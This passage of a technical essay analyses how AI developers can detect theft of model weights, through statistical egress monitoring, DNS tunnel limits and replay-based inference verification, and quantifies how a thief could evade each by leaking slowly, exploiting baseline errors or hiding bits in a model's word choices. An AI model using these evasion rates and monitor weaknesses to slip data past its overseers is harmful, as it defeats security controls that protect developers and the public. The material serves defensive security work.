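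A developer could run its own test by sending out a file of random data, which looks much like an encrypted weight file, without warning the analysts. If the detector caught ten such thefts out of ten, its true detection rate could still plausibly be as low as 74%. To be reasonably confident that the rate was above 90%, the developer would need 29 successes in a row. Run one after another, 29 transfers would take less than a day at 10 Gbit/s (about 27 minutes each), but almost 15 years at 1 Mbit/s. The developer would therefore have to test its defences against slow theft by adding simulated transfers to recorded traffic, as Ho and colleagues did with logins, and then checking a few of the results with real transfers.

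## Whether slow theft of a very large file is easier or harder to detect

A thief who takes a small part of the weights each day can keep every day's traffic within its normal range. But the file is so large that the theft must go on for months, and each day gives the defender more evidence. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes fast leaks that finish before anyone can respond, leaks that last days or weeks, and leaks so slow that the stolen model may lose its value before the thief has all of it. The paper argues that any detector forces a thief to choose between getting caught and going slowly. How slowly the thief must go depends mainly on whether the defender judges each day alone or adds up the evidence from many days.

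### Adding up the evidence

Suppose a thief takes r gigabytes a day from a file of size S, so the theft lasts T = S/r days. Over that time, the thief adds rT to the lab's total traffic. The random variation in the total also grows, but more slowly, because high days and low days partly cancel out. If the days are independent and each has a standard deviation of σ, the total has a standard deviation of σ√T. The cumulative signal is the first quantity divided by the second:

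rT / (σ√T) = r√T/σ = S/(σ√T)

A slower theft therefore produces a weaker signal, but going four times as slowly only halves it. If the lab raises an alarm when the total is z standard deviations above its expected value, the shortest theft whose signal doesn't exceed that level takes

T = (S/(zσ))² days

For the example lab, with S = 2,000 GB, σ = 20 GB and z = 5, the theft would have to last 20² = 400 days, at 5 GB a day, to stay below the threshold. Five standard deviations is a strict threshold, which a single comparison would exceed by chance only about once in 3.5 million times. With z = 3, the theft would have to last about 1,100 days.

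A detector that tests each day separately at z = 5 has a threshold of 100 GB. A thief who takes exactly 100 GB a day finishes in 20 days, so combining evidence across days makes the theft take 20 times as long.

That comparison slightly understates how well the simpler detector works. At 5 GB a day, the total has an even chance of being over the threshold when the theft ends. At 100 GB a day, the thief has an even chance of setting off an alarm each day, and about a one in a million chance of getting through all 20 days without one. To have an even chance of finishing without an alarm, the thief would have to slow down to about 59 GB a day and take 34 days. Compared with that, adding up the evidence makes the theft take about 12 times as long.

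In the formula, the length of the theft grows with the square of the file's size. If the weights took up 1 TB instead of 2 TB, the 400 days would fall to 100. The thief would have half as much to take, and could also take 10 GB a day instead of 5 GB, because the lab would have fewer days of evidence. A thief could get the same reduction by shrinking a 2 TB file to 1 TB before sending it. Against a detector that judges each day alone, halving the file only halves the time.

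The thief with the 1 Mbit/s connection, who needs 185 days to take the whole file at 10.8 GB a day, would therefore probably fail. The signal reaches five standard deviations after about 86 days, when the thief has less than half of the file.

### Page's CUSUM and Lorden's bound

So far, we have assumed that the lab starts counting on the day the theft begins. A real lab doesn't know that date, and a total that started two years earlier would include two years of irrelevant variation. In 1954, the statistician E. S. Page proposed a solution called the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, a sequential test that adds up evidence as data arrive and can raise an alarm at any time.

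Each day, CUSUM calculates a log-likelihood ratio, which is the logarithm of the probability of that day's traffic during a theft divided by its probability otherwise. According to *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), this number is on average negative before a change and positive after it. CUSUM keeps a running total and raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold. It resets the total to zero whenever it becomes negative, so a long quiet period doesn't offset the evidence of a later theft.

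To look for a theft of 5 GB a day with CUSUM, the example lab subtracts 2.5 GB from each day's residual and adds the result to the running total. The total tends to fall by 2.5 GB a day in normal times and rise by 2.5 GB a day during the theft. A threshold of about 240 GB gives one false alarm every two years on average, the same as the lab's daily detector with its threshold of 60 GB. CUSUM detects the theft after an average of 75 days, when about 375 GB has gone. The daily detector would take an average of 336 days.

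In *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution* (1971), Gary Lorden asked how fast any such test could be. He measured a test by its worst-case average delay, which assumes that the change comes on the least convenient date and after the least helpful run of data. If γ is the average time between false alarms, the shortest possible delay is approximately

log γ / D

when γ is large. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average amount that each day of theft adds to the log-likelihood ratio. Lorden showed that CUSUM achieves this delay in the limit, and George Moustakides later proved that it is exactly optimal by Lorden's measure. A similar bound applies to a less pessimistic measure by Moshe Pollak, which averages over the earlier data, according to *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026).

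Because of the logarithm, the defender can make false alarms much rarer without lengthening the detection delay proportionally. If the example lab wanted one false alarm every 20 years instead of every two, the average delay in detecting the 5 GB thief would rise from 75 days to 143. The thief, however, benefits from slowing down, because the divergence for normally distributed traffic is D = r²/(2σ²). Halving the daily amount leaves only a quarter as much evidence each day.

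Lorden's formula assumes that the size of the change stays fixed as γ grows. A thief who knows how often the lab tolerates false alarms can choose a smaller theft accordingly, and Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026), in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, prove that the formula then breaks down. At 1 GB a day it predicts a delay of about 5,300 days, which is absurd for a detector that goes off by chance every 730. Their earlier paper, *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2025), uses exact formulas for traffic that the defender watches continuously. With μ = r/σ and an alarm threshold of h,

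average time to a false alarm = (2/μ²)(e^h − h − 1)

average delay = (2/μ²)(e^(−h) + h − 1)

The table gives the results of these formulas for the example lab, with one false alarm every two years and CUSUM tuned to the thief's actual rate.

| Daily theft | Time to take 2 TB | Average time to first alarm | Average amount taken by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 GB | 100 days | 10 days | about 200 GB |
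| 10.8 GB | 185 days | 26 days | about 275 GB |
| 5 GB | 400 days | 75 days | about 375 GB |
| 2.5 GB | 800 days | 166 days | about 415 GB |
| 1 GB | 2,000 days | 348 days | about 350 GB |

Slowing down increases the thief's average haul only until the rate falls to about 2.5 GB a day. Below that, the extra time doesn't make up for taking less each day. The largest average haul is about a fifth of the file. Ramtin and colleagues show that this maximum grows in proportion to √γ. For it to reach 2 TB, the lab would have to allow no more than one false alarm in about 46 years, and the thief would have to keep stealing for more than ten years.

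These are averages, and a lucky thief will go undetected for longer. The chance of taking 5 GB a day for all 400 days without an alarm is at most about 3%. The lab also doesn't know the thief's rate in advance. If it sets its CUSUM to detect 5 GB a day and the thief takes 2 GB, the running total still tends to fall. Running several CUSUMs with different settings mostly fixes this. Splitting the false-alarm budget among them adds little delay, because the delay grows with the logarithm of γ.

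However, an alarm is weak evidence of a very slow theft. At 1 GB a day, alarms come only about twice as often as they would by chance. An analyst who finds nothing odd in the traffic may well dismiss a real alarm.

### The square-root law

Researchers who study hidden communication had already found the same relationship between time and quantity. *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (Bash, Goeckel and Towsley, 2012) describes a sender, Alice, who transmits a radio signal to Bob while a warden, Willie, tries to detect whether she is transmitting. Bob and Willie both receive the signal mixed with random noise. Willie knows everything about Alice and Bob's method except the secret codebook they share.

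Willie raises a false alarm with probability α and misses a real transmission with probability β. If he guessed at random, α + β would equal 1. Bash and colleagues prove that Alice can keep this sum as close to 1 as she likes while sending a number of bits proportional to √n, where n is the number of times she uses the channel. If the number of bits grows faster than √n, either Willie almost certainly detects her or Bob can't read the message reliably.

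The square root appears because each use of the channel produces evidence proportional to the square of Alice's signal power, P, so n uses produce evidence proportional to nP². To keep that total constant as n grows, Alice has to make P proportional to 1/√n. The amount she can send per use is proportional to P, so the total amount she can send is proportional to n × 1/√n, or √n.

A thief's extra traffic behaves in the same way. Each day's evidence is proportional to r², and solving the earlier formula for S gives S = zσ√T, so a thief who waits four times as long can take only twice as much. In the radio problem, Alice hides in the random strength of a noisy signal, while the thief adds bytes to a total, but in both cases a weak signal becomes detectable if it continues long enough.

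Andrew Ker of Oxford University found a square-root law for messages hidden in images. In *Batch Steganography and Pooled Steganalysis*, a criminal divides a secret message among many images on a computer, and an investigator combines the evidence from all of them. No single image can give a reliable answer, just as no single day can at the example lab. But if the investigator averages the results, the amount the criminal can safely hide grows only as the square root of the number of images. Ker measured the false positive rate at the point where the investigator misses half of the hidden messages, which corresponds to the even chance in the 400-day calculation. *The square root law of steganographic capacity* (2008) later tested the idea within single images of different sizes, using three hiding methods and four detectors, and the results closely matched the law.

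Ker also found that the errors of real image detectors often have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution. A few extreme values can dominate an average, so evidence builds up more slowly. The example lab's daily totals may behave similarly if it occasionally makes enormous uploads. With a tail index of 1.5, one of the heavy-tailed cases Ker's formula covers, doubling the file's size would make the theft take about 2.8 times as long instead of four times.

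One remedy is to count the days above the expected total, ignoring how far above it they are. A thief who takes 5 GB a day raises the share of such days from 50% to about 60%. Over 400 days, the lab would see about 240 high days instead of 200, a difference of four standard deviations. A few enormous uploads would hardly affect the count. But a thief who took all 2 TB in one day would add at most one high day. Ker likewise found that the best way to evade this test is to fill a few images completely. The lab would therefore need to combine the count with an ordinary daily threshold.

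### A baseline that is slightly wrong

All of these results assume that the lab knows its expected traffic exactly. If its estimate could be wrong by as much as 10 GB a day, and the lab therefore tolerates a lasting excess of that size, a thief can take 10 GB a day for 200 days without ever setting off an alarm. Waiting longer doesn't help the lab, because an error in the baseline adds up just as fast as a theft does. The time the thief needs to avoid detection is now proportional to the size of the file rather than to its square.

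The thief can finish even sooner by also exploiting the random variation. If the lab allows for a lasting excess of 10 GB a day plus five standard deviations of noise, a theft of 20 GB a day reaches the alarm level only as it finishes, after 100 days. An uncertainty of 1% in the lab's normal traffic therefore cuts the time needed from 400 days to 100, the same reduction as halving the file.

An uncertainty of that size is plausible. Each of the example lab's seven expected daily totals is a median of only eight values, so if the lab stopped updating them, their average would typically be wrong by about 3 GB a day by chance. Over 400 days, that error would add up to about three standard deviations, even with no theft. Growth is a larger problem, because a lab that gains 1% more customers may send out 10 GB more every day.

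The same weakness appears in radio. *On Covert Communication with Noise Uncertainty* (2016) describes earlier work in which Alice could break the square-root law when Willie was unsure how much noise to expect. She could send at a constant rate instead of sending less and less each time. The earlier work assumed the noise level that was worst for Willie, whereas the 2016 paper accounts for how likely each level is. The example lab's 10 GB is also a worst case. The lab's baseline may be more accurate on an average day, but a thief who can see its traffic figures could wait for a favourable period.

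*From Classical to Quantum Channels* (2026) lists other conditions under which the law can fail, including a friendly jammer who adds random noise to confuse the warden and a sender who knows the current state of the channel. In the example lab, the counterpart of a jammer would be an accomplice who makes legitimate traffic less predictable. A thief who controlled a busy server might not need an accomplice, because they could send the weights while holding back an equal amount of normal traffic, which would leave the total unchanged. No method of adding up totals would detect that, so the lab would have to notice that expected traffic was missing.

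A better baseline needs better information as well as more data. For instance, the lab could predict its traffic from the number of answers it sends to customers. If customers asked 1% more questions and traffic rose by 1% as a result, the residual (actual minus predicted traffic) would stay near zero. A thief's traffic would still stand out, unless it travelled inside the answers.

### Traffic that stays high for weeks

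The formula also assumes that a busy day says nothing about the next day. If a large project keeps traffic high for several weeks, the high and low days don't cancel out so quickly. Statisticians describe the most persistent cases as long-range dependence and measure them with the Hurst exponent, H. The standard deviation of a total over T days is then σT^H instead of σ√T, and the shortest undetected theft takes

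T = (S/(zσ))^(1/H) days

Independent days have H = 0.5, which gives 400 days, as before. With H = 0.8, the number falls to 20^1.25, or about 42 days, at 47 GB a day. An H of 0.8 corresponds to the β = 0.4 in the earlier example of averaging self-similar traffic, since H = 1 − β/2.

| Hurst exponent | Shortest undetected theft of 2 TB |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 400 days |
| 0.6 | 147 days |
| 0.7 | 72 days |
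| 0.8 | 42 days |
| 0.9 | 28 days |
| 1.0 | 20 days |

Even slight persistence from one day to the next makes a large difference. In the table's last row, adding up evidence across days works no better than judging each day alone, because one unusually busy day keeps all the following days busy too.

There is strong evidence that internet traffic has long-range dependence over short periods. *Scaling in Internet Traffic* (Fontugne, Abry and colleagues, 2017) analysed 1,176 recordings made between 2001 and 2014 on a network that connects Japanese universities to the internet, and consistently found long-range dependence at the longer timescales it examined. It also confirmed the usual explanation, that transfer sizes have heavy tails, so a few very large transfers keep traffic high for a long time. That explanation should apply to an AI developer, which moves some very large files.

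But each of those recordings lasted only 15 minutes, and the one longer recording covered three days. They show how traffic varies over seconds, minutes and hours, but not whether a busy Monday makes a busy Friday more likely. The value of 0.8 for the example lab's daily totals is therefore an assumption. Fontugne and colleagues also point out that changes in a network, such as attacks or new equipment, can be hard to tell apart from true long-range dependence.

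A lab could measure H from its own records, but not very precisely, because a year contains only nine separate 40-day totals. It may do better to remove what makes the daily residuals depend on each other. If it knows that a project sent 30 GB a day to a partner throughout March, for example, it can subtract that traffic before adding up the residuals, which should then be closer to independent.

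### Retraining and theft from many machines

Retraining, which gradually absorbs a steady theft into the baseline, also limits how long the lab can add up evidence. The details depend on the method, but a detector that discards data older than w days can't add up evidence for much longer than w days, so the thief's signal levels off at about r√w/σ. If the example lab's detector keeps 56 days of data, the lab would at best limit the thief to about 13 GB a day, and the theft would take about 150 days. The time is again proportional to the size of the file instead of its square.

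A thief who increases the daily amount gradually is even harder to detect, because each week's traffic looks much like the previous week's. Comparing traffic with an old baseline reveals the gradual increase, but it also reveals every legitimate change since then. The lab then has to separate the theft from its own growth, which is difficult when a theft of 5 GB a day is only 0.5% of its traffic.

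Spreading the theft over many machines makes much less difference, as long as the lab also monitors the total. Suppose the lab's 2,000 machines contribute equally and independently to its egress, so each machine's daily traffic has a standard deviation of about 0.45 GB. If the thief sends 5 GB a day through one machine, its traffic rises by 11 standard deviations on the first day. If the thief divides the 5 GB equally among all the machines, each sends an extra 2.5 MB a day. Over 400 days, the theft adds only about a tenth of a standard deviation to each machine's cumulative traffic, but five standard deviations to the lab's.

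The lab should therefore monitor both. Running a separate CUSUM for every machine would multiply the false alarms by 2,000 if the thresholds stayed the same, but raising the thresholds enough to compensate delays detection only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of machines. Thefts that use a few dozen machines fall between these two cases, so methods for many streams of data, the subject of *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, are useful. None of these methods help if some of the traffic leaves by a route that the lab doesn't count.

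### A limit on hidden messages in domain-name lookups

Researchers have calculated how much data could escape unnoticed through one such route, the domain name system. *Practical Comprehensive Bounds on Surreptitious Communication Over DNS* (Paxson, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2013) begins with an example of a message that nobody could find, in which an infected computer looks up either www.attacker.com or mail.attacker.com once a day and its choice conveys one bit. Since the researchers could not detect every hidden message, they set out to detect every one above a certain size.

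A thief can hide data in the names a computer looks up, the type of record it requests, and the time between requests. For each computer and each registered domain, such as attacker.com, the method collects a day's lookups and compresses these three kinds of information separately. Compression removes repetition but keeps everything needed to reconstruct the original, including any hidden message. The total compressed size is therefore an upper limit on the size of the message. When Paxson and colleagues hid files of known size in lookups, the estimates were 5–11% too high and never too low.

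The method flags a domain when one computer's lookups of it could have carried more than 4 kB in a day. An analyst then inspects the domain, and if it is harmless the system doesn't report it again. Paxson and colleagues tried the method on 230 billion lookups and found 59 confirmed tunnels, most of them in a very large collection of internet providers' traffic. At the organisations where they could tell individual computers apart, the 4 kB limit led to only one or two investigations a week. Adding up the lengths of the names instead would have raised 200 times as many alerts. The limit can't be much lower, because at one of these organisations a limit of 256 bytes would have meant about 50 times as much work.

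At 4 kB a day, 2 TB would take more than 1.3 million years. However, the limit applies separately to each pair of computer and domain. A thief who controlled ten computers and registered ten domains could send 100 times as much, which would still take over 13,000 years. With all of the example lab's 2,000 machines and 1,000 domains, the thief could send about 8 GB a day and finish in about eight months.

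That last case is far-fetched. It would take at least 32 million lookups a day, nearly as many as Paxson and colleagues counted on a sample day at a national laboratory with more than 9,000 active computers. Counting all the lab's lookups should reveal it. But Paxson and colleagues acknowledge that a thief who combined many computers with many domains might be extremely difficult to detect at the thresholds they used. They suggest measuring all of a computer's lookups together, after removing those to well-known domains.

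Unlike a learned baseline, the 4 kB limit doesn't change with traffic, so a thief can't raise it by starting slowly. The weak point is the list of domains that analysts have already approved, since a thief who took over one of them could use it freely.

### When size helps the defender

The size of the weights helps detection most when the lab adds up evidence over a long period, knows its normal traffic accurately, and has daily variation that mostly cancels out. The next table compares results for the full file and a file half the size, all at five standard deviations. The third row assumes the thief takes exactly the 10 GB a day that the lab tolerates.

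| What the lab can do | 2 TB | 1 TB |
|---|---|---|
| Add up evidence against an exact baseline | 400 days | 100 days |
| The same, but traffic is persistent (H = 0.8) | 42 days | 18 days |
| Add up evidence, but tolerate a lasting excess of 10 GB a day | 200 days | 100 days |
| Add up evidence for eight weeks at most | 150 days | 75 days |
| Judge each day alone | 20 days | 10 days |

A larger file takes longer to steal in every row, but doubling its size quadruples the time only in the first. The first row is also the least realistic, because it requires more than a year of stable traffic. For a lab whose business is growing quickly, a few months is a more believable estimate of how long a careful thief would need.

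In the formula, the time a thief needs to avoid detection depends on S/σ, the size of the file relative to the daily variation in traffic, so a larger file is not always harder to steal unnoticed. If a lab's models and traffic both become ten times larger, and the variation grows in proportion, the thief needs no more time than before. If the variation were 400 GB a day instead of 20 GB, the thief could take the whole 2 TB in a single day without triggering even the ideal detector at five standard deviations. If a short list of permitted destinations reduced the standard deviation to 2 GB, the theft would take about 110 years by the ideal calculation, though errors in the baseline would matter long before then.

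The argument does not apply to small secrets. A thief can send any file under 100 GB out of the example lab in one day without exceeding a threshold of five standard deviations. An encryption key may be only 32 bytes, which fits in one domain-name lookup. Even at one bit a day, as in Paxson and colleagues' example, a thief could send the key in 256 days, while the weights would take about 44 billion years. If the thief already has an encrypted copy of the weights, perhaps from a stolen backup disk, they only need to steal the key.

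## Detecting weights hidden in a model's own answers

A developer can block or limit most of the traffic that leaves its weight servers, but it can't block the answers to customers without shutting down the service. An intruder who controls one of those servers could hide pieces of the weights in the model's choice of words, and an accomplice posing as a customer could recover them. Hiding a message inside ordinary-looking text is called steganography. The answers don't have to be longer or more frequent than usual, so the example lab's egress detector would have no extra traffic to detect.

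If the lab's 1 TB a day is all text at four bytes per token, it contains 250 billion tokens. Alibaba's openly available Qwen3-30B has a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, so each token can carry at most about 17.2 bits. At that rate a thief could send 2 TB in under four days, but the answers would be gibberish. The defender tries to force the thief as far below that maximum as possible.

### Flagging improbable text

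An early proposal, *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* (Karvonen, 2024), suggested looking for gibberish by passing all outgoing text through a small language model and flagging text to which that model assigns a low probability. The usual measure is perplexity, the exponential of the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave each token. If every token has a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2. Random tokens have a perplexity of at least the size of the vocabulary.

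The filter takes little compute, and it can still work if it raises many false alarms. Karvonen calculated that a data centre could let through 100 MB of flagged text every day, because a thief limited to that amount would need 20,000 days to send 2 TB.

However, a thief can hide the weights in ordinary text, because most sentences can continue in several natural ways and choosing among them hardly changes the perplexity. If there are on average two equally good choices for each token, each token can carry one bit. The thief could then send 31 GB a day from the example lab and finish in 64 days. A stricter filter would also flag legitimate answers that are hard to predict, such as lists of random passwords.

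This kind of filter fails easily, as an experiment on a related problem shows. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) tests ways to detect companies that secretly serve a cheaper, compressed version of a model. The researchers compressed Llama 3.1 8B and adjusted one setting until its answers were, on average, exactly as improbable as the original model's. Detectors that relied on improbability then did little better than chance, even though they used the original model to judge the text. A method that replayed the answers remained accurate.

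### How a trusted server replays an answer

Language models choose their words partly at random, but the computer generates the random numbers from a starting value called a seed. Anyone who has the model, the question and the seed can therefore recompute almost the same answer. Rinberg and colleagues used this to build a defence called inference verification, in which a trusted server recomputes a sample of the answers to check that the main server did not tamper with them.

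The system that passes messages between customers and the model logs every question and answer, along with the seed and the exact versions of the model and software. An isolated verification server picks some of the logged answers at random and runs each one, with its question, through a trusted copy of the model in a single pass. This gives the model's score for every possible token at every position. The check typically has three to five times the throughput of generating an answer, because the model can process all the positions at once. Since the logged answer supplies the context at each position, a mismatch at one token doesn't invalidate the comparison at later ones.

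Next, the verification server recreates the random numbers from the seed and works out which token the model should have chosen. Many systems use Gumbel-max sampling, which picks the token i with the highest value of

ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ

where ℓᵢ is the model's score for the token, gᵢ is a random number fixed by the seed, and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness counts.

Suppose the totals at one position are 2.50 for "sofa", 2.49 for "couch" and 0.40 for "piano". The model should choose "sofa". If the customer received "couch", the cause may be a tiny numerical difference between the two servers, because the totals for "sofa" and "couch" differ by only 0.01. Such a difference can't plausibly explain "piano", whose total is 2.10 lower than that of "sofa".

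Harmless differences arise because computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result. The order depends on the type of chip, the software, and how many other requests the server is processing at the same time. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, a tiny difference can also change which sub-networks the model uses.

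Karvonen and colleagues found that more than 98% of tokens matched exactly, and that where they didn't, there were usually only two or three candidates. The replay method reliably detected the smallest changes to Qwen3-30B when both servers used the same chips and software, but not when honest answers came from several types of chip.

The paper also tested a method that compares the model's internal numbers instead of its words. This method detected heavy compression from just two tokens, but it cannot detect hidden messages, because a thief could write any text, run it through the genuine model and report the correct internal numbers. Detecting hidden messages requires checking the choice of words.

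### How much a thief could still send

Rinberg and colleagues calculated the most information a thief could send, by any hiding method, without producing a token that the check rejects. If the check would accept k different tokens at some position, the thief's choice there carries at most log₂ k bits, which is zero for one acceptable token and one bit for two.

The check classifies a token as safe if numerical noise could plausibly explain it. It classifies any other token as suspicious if the token is among the model's top few choices before random numbers are applied, and as dangerous otherwise. With a cut-off at about the top eight, a suspicious token can carry at most 3 bits.

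For Qwen3-30B, this limited a thief to less than 0.5% of the maximum, a slowdown of more than 200 times, with a false positive rate below 0.01%. That rate counts only the honest tokens that the check classifies as dangerous. Up to another 0.5% of honest tokens could be classified as suspicious. The test used ordinary conversations and answers of up to 500 tokens. Longer questions, of up to 12,000 tokens, weakened the results only slightly.

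The 200-fold figure depends on what customers ask. *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification* (Kezins, 2026) measured a 146-fold slowdown for Qwen3-30B with ordinary prompts, and a 60- to 118-fold slowdown across six models when the thief also controlled the prompts. The next table applies these figures to the example lab.

| Defence | Most a token can carry | Most a thief can send in a day | Time for 2 TB |
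|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.2 bits | 538 GB | 3.7 days |
| Perplexity filter, two good choices per token | 1 bit | 31 GB | 64 days |
| Verification, 60 times slower | 0.29 bits | 9 GB | 7 months |
| Verification, 146 times slower | 0.12 bits | 3.7 GB | 18 months |
| Verification, 200 times slower | 0.09 bits | 2.7 GB | 2 years |

The times for verification are worst cases for the defender, calculated as if the thief exploits every acceptable alternative perfectly. But a busy commercial service may have more acceptable alternatives than a quiet test machine. Rinberg and colleagues sent one prompt to OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini 1,000 times with the same seed. The answers diverged at about 5% of the points where they could have, compared with 0.2% for Llama 3.1 8B on the researchers' own machine.

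The verification server doesn't need to check every answer. If 1% of answers carry hidden data, a random sample of about 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one. The example lab sends about 500 million answers a day, at 500 tokens each. If the server checked one in 10,000, it would reach 460 in about 13 minutes. By then, a thief who filled 1% of answers with raw data would have sent only about 50 MB.

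False alarms are a bigger problem than the amount of computation required. At a false positive rate of 0.01% per token, about 5% of honest 500-token answers would contain at least one token wrongly flagged as dangerous. If one flagged token were enough to raise an alarm, a lab checking 50,000 such answers a day would get about 2,400 false alarms. Rinberg and colleagues deliberately left open how a developer should combine the evidence from many tokens.

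### Adding up evidence across answers

A sequential test can do this, as CUSUM does for daily traffic. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) uses an e-process, a running measure of evidence that starts at 1 and does not rise on average as long as the server is not leaking weights.

Simply noting whether an answer contains a mismatch is nearly useless. In their tests, between 41% and 87% of honest answers contained at least one, depending on the model. But most honest mismatches are near-ties, like "sofa" and "couch", so the test also records how wide the margin was. For a given margin, let A be 1 if the answer contains a mismatch at least that wide, and 0 if it doesn't. After each answer, the test updates the evidence M:

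new M = old M × (1 + λ(A − q))

Here q is a cautious upper estimate of the share of honest answers with such a mismatch. The developer calculates q in advance from trusted answers. The number λ sets how strongly the test reacts. It depends only on earlier answers, and it is zero unless the share of mismatches among them has exceeded q.

For example, suppose q is 10% and a leak raises the share of answers with a wide mismatch to 40%. The best value of λ is then (0.4 − 0.1)/(0.1 × 0.9), or about 3.3. Each answer with a wide mismatch multiplies the evidence by 4, and each answer without one multiplies it by two-thirds. If the server is honest and the true share is 10%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × ⅔ = 1, so the evidence does not grow on average. During the leak, it typically grows by about 36% per answer and passes 200 after about 17 answers.

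Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues run this calculation for seven margins at once and raise an alarm when the average of the seven reaches 200. Ville's inequality (1939) explains the choice of 200. A quantity that starts at 1, never becomes negative and doesn't rise on average has at most a 1 in 200 chance, or 0.5%, of ever reaching 200. There is also at most a 0.5% chance that the estimates of q are too low, so the total chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the test runs. The example lab's CUSUM, by contrast, produces a false alarm every two years on average.

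The researchers tested four models against a simpler leak, in which the thief doesn't know the seed, and a stealthier one, in which the thief knows it and can keep the deliberate mismatches close to those that occur naturally. For each setting, the researchers drew 1,000 sequences of 250 answers. The table shows the results for the simpler leak and for the fastest version of the stealthier one.

| Model | Honest answers with a mismatch | Simpler leak: median answers before alarm | Stealthier leak: bits per token | Stealthier leak: caught within 250 answers |
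|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 41% | 6 | 0.036 | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 79% | 9 | 0.047 | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 87% | 10 | 0.046 | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-30B | 75% | 14 | 0.030 | 0% |

The e-process test caught the simpler leak in every sequence and never raised a false alarm. For comparison, Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tried raising an alarm at the first token that Rinberg and colleagues' check classifies as dangerous. That rule raised false alarms on nearly every honest sequence and never caught the simpler leak, whose tokens were always among the model's top choices. The e-process's lack of false alarms is limited evidence, because all 1,000 honest sequences for a model came from the same 250 answers. The 1% limit on false alarms rests on the mathematics instead.

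The two models with poor results for the stealthier leak both use a mixture-of-experts architecture. Their honest answers contained more mismatches at wide margins, which made the leak easier to hide. But the researchers tested only four models, so they could not tell whether the architecture was the cause.

### What a missed leak would cost

At 0.03 bits per token, the rate that went undetected on Qwen3-30B, a thief could send about 0.94 GB a day from the example lab. Taking all 2 TB of weights would take nearly six years. Even at 0.046 bits per token, which almost always escaped detection on OLMoE, it would take nearly four years. By then the lab would probably have replaced the model several times. The same rate is far more dangerous for small secrets, since a 256-bit encryption key would fit into about 8,500 tokens, or 17 answers.

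The missed leaks might also be easier to catch in practice, because the test used only 250 answers, and a lab that checked 50,000 a day would get through that many in about seven minutes. But checking more answers helps only if the leak raises the share of mismatches above q, and the researchers had only 125 answers from which to estimate q for each model. With so few, their method has to allow that 5.6% of honest answers may contain a certain kind of mismatch, even if none of the 125 did. With 12,500 answers, that allowance would fall to about 0.06%, and the method could detect much weaker leaks.

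However, every leak in the experiment began with the first answer that the test examined. The strength of the test's reaction depends on the average over all earlier answers, so it reacts more slowly to a leak that follows a long honest period. Suppose that 5% of honest answers contain a wide mismatch, q is 10%, and a leak raises the share to 40%. If the leak begins after a month of honest answers, about five days pass before the overall average exceeds 10% and the evidence can start to grow. CUSUM avoids this problem by resetting to zero. The lab could restart the e-process regularly, but each restart would add another chance of a false alarm.

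### What the check takes for granted

Replay works only if the thief does not control the verification server and the log contains exactly what customers received. If a thief can send one answer and log another, the replay will not detect it. The thief also must not be able to choose the seeds or predict which answers the server will check. Rinberg and colleagues suggest using several independently run verification servers and strictly limiting what they can send out, since they also hold copies of the weights. The replay does not check timing, so a thief could still send a message by delaying answers.

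The 1% limit on false alarms holds only under further conditions. The developer must estimate q from answers it knows are honest, because a leak already under way would become part of the estimate. The mix of prompts must also stay the same. If customers start asking for longer answers, more answers will contain a mismatch by chance. A new model, new chips or new serving software can also change the rate of harmless mismatches, so the developer has to recalibrate after any such change.

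Removing the harmless differences would make detection much simpler, because any mismatch would then be a fault or an attack. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab published software that adds numbers in the same order regardless of how busy the server is. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the software gave identical answers in 1,000 runs of Qwen3-8B but cut the server's output by about 61.5%. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a method that slows the server less. The server generates tokens quickly, recomputes recent ones using a fixed order of addition, and releases them only if the results match. This makes answers reproducible, but it gives no protection if the thief controls the machine that does the recomputing.

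Standard serving software now offers deterministic modes, though they don't yet work in every case. *Vosti* (Qin, Du et al., 2026) tested two such modes, each in two configurations. On Google's Gemma 3 4B, the model's scores still varied in all four configurations, for instance when the server processed a prompt alone and then alongside others. Some of these differences could change the chosen word. The paper's own system, also called Vosti, gave identical scores in all 5,488 comparisons and comes with a computer-checked proof, but it is slower than the ordinary modes of the same software. A developer would still need the trusted log and the verification server, and both servers would have to use the same kind of chip.

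### Recomputing normal behaviour

Network anomaly detection has to estimate what traffic would have looked like without a theft, whereas inference verification can recompute what the model should have answered. Growth in the number of customers can hide a theft from the egress detector, but it doesn't affect verification, which compares each answer with its own recomputed version. A thief also can't shift the baseline by leaking slowly at first, as long as the lab calibrates the check on trusted answers.

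The replay also narrows Sommer and Paxson's semantic gap. An unusual upload may be legitimate, but an answer that differs widely from its replay is wrong, whoever asked for it. The cause is still more likely to be a software fault than theft. Karvonen and colleagues mention a fault at Anthropic that made Claude's answers worse for weeks before anyone found it, so a developer might want to run the check even if it never expects a theft.

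The same principle may be useful outside a single company. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* (Petrie and Mühlhäuser, 2026) applies it to agreements on the use of AI chips, under which the party being checked must show that permitted computations explain the data its machines send out.

This check doesn't work for most of a developer's other outbound traffic. No seed determines which files an engineer uploads to a partner, so the developer still has to rely on learned baselines or fixed limits for those transfers.

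## The race between detection and completed theft

Egress monitoring and inference verification can slow a thief down, but somebody still has to recognise the theft and stop it before the thief has copied out all the weights. Whether they have enough time depends on several intervals that are easy to confuse.

### Four intervals and one condition

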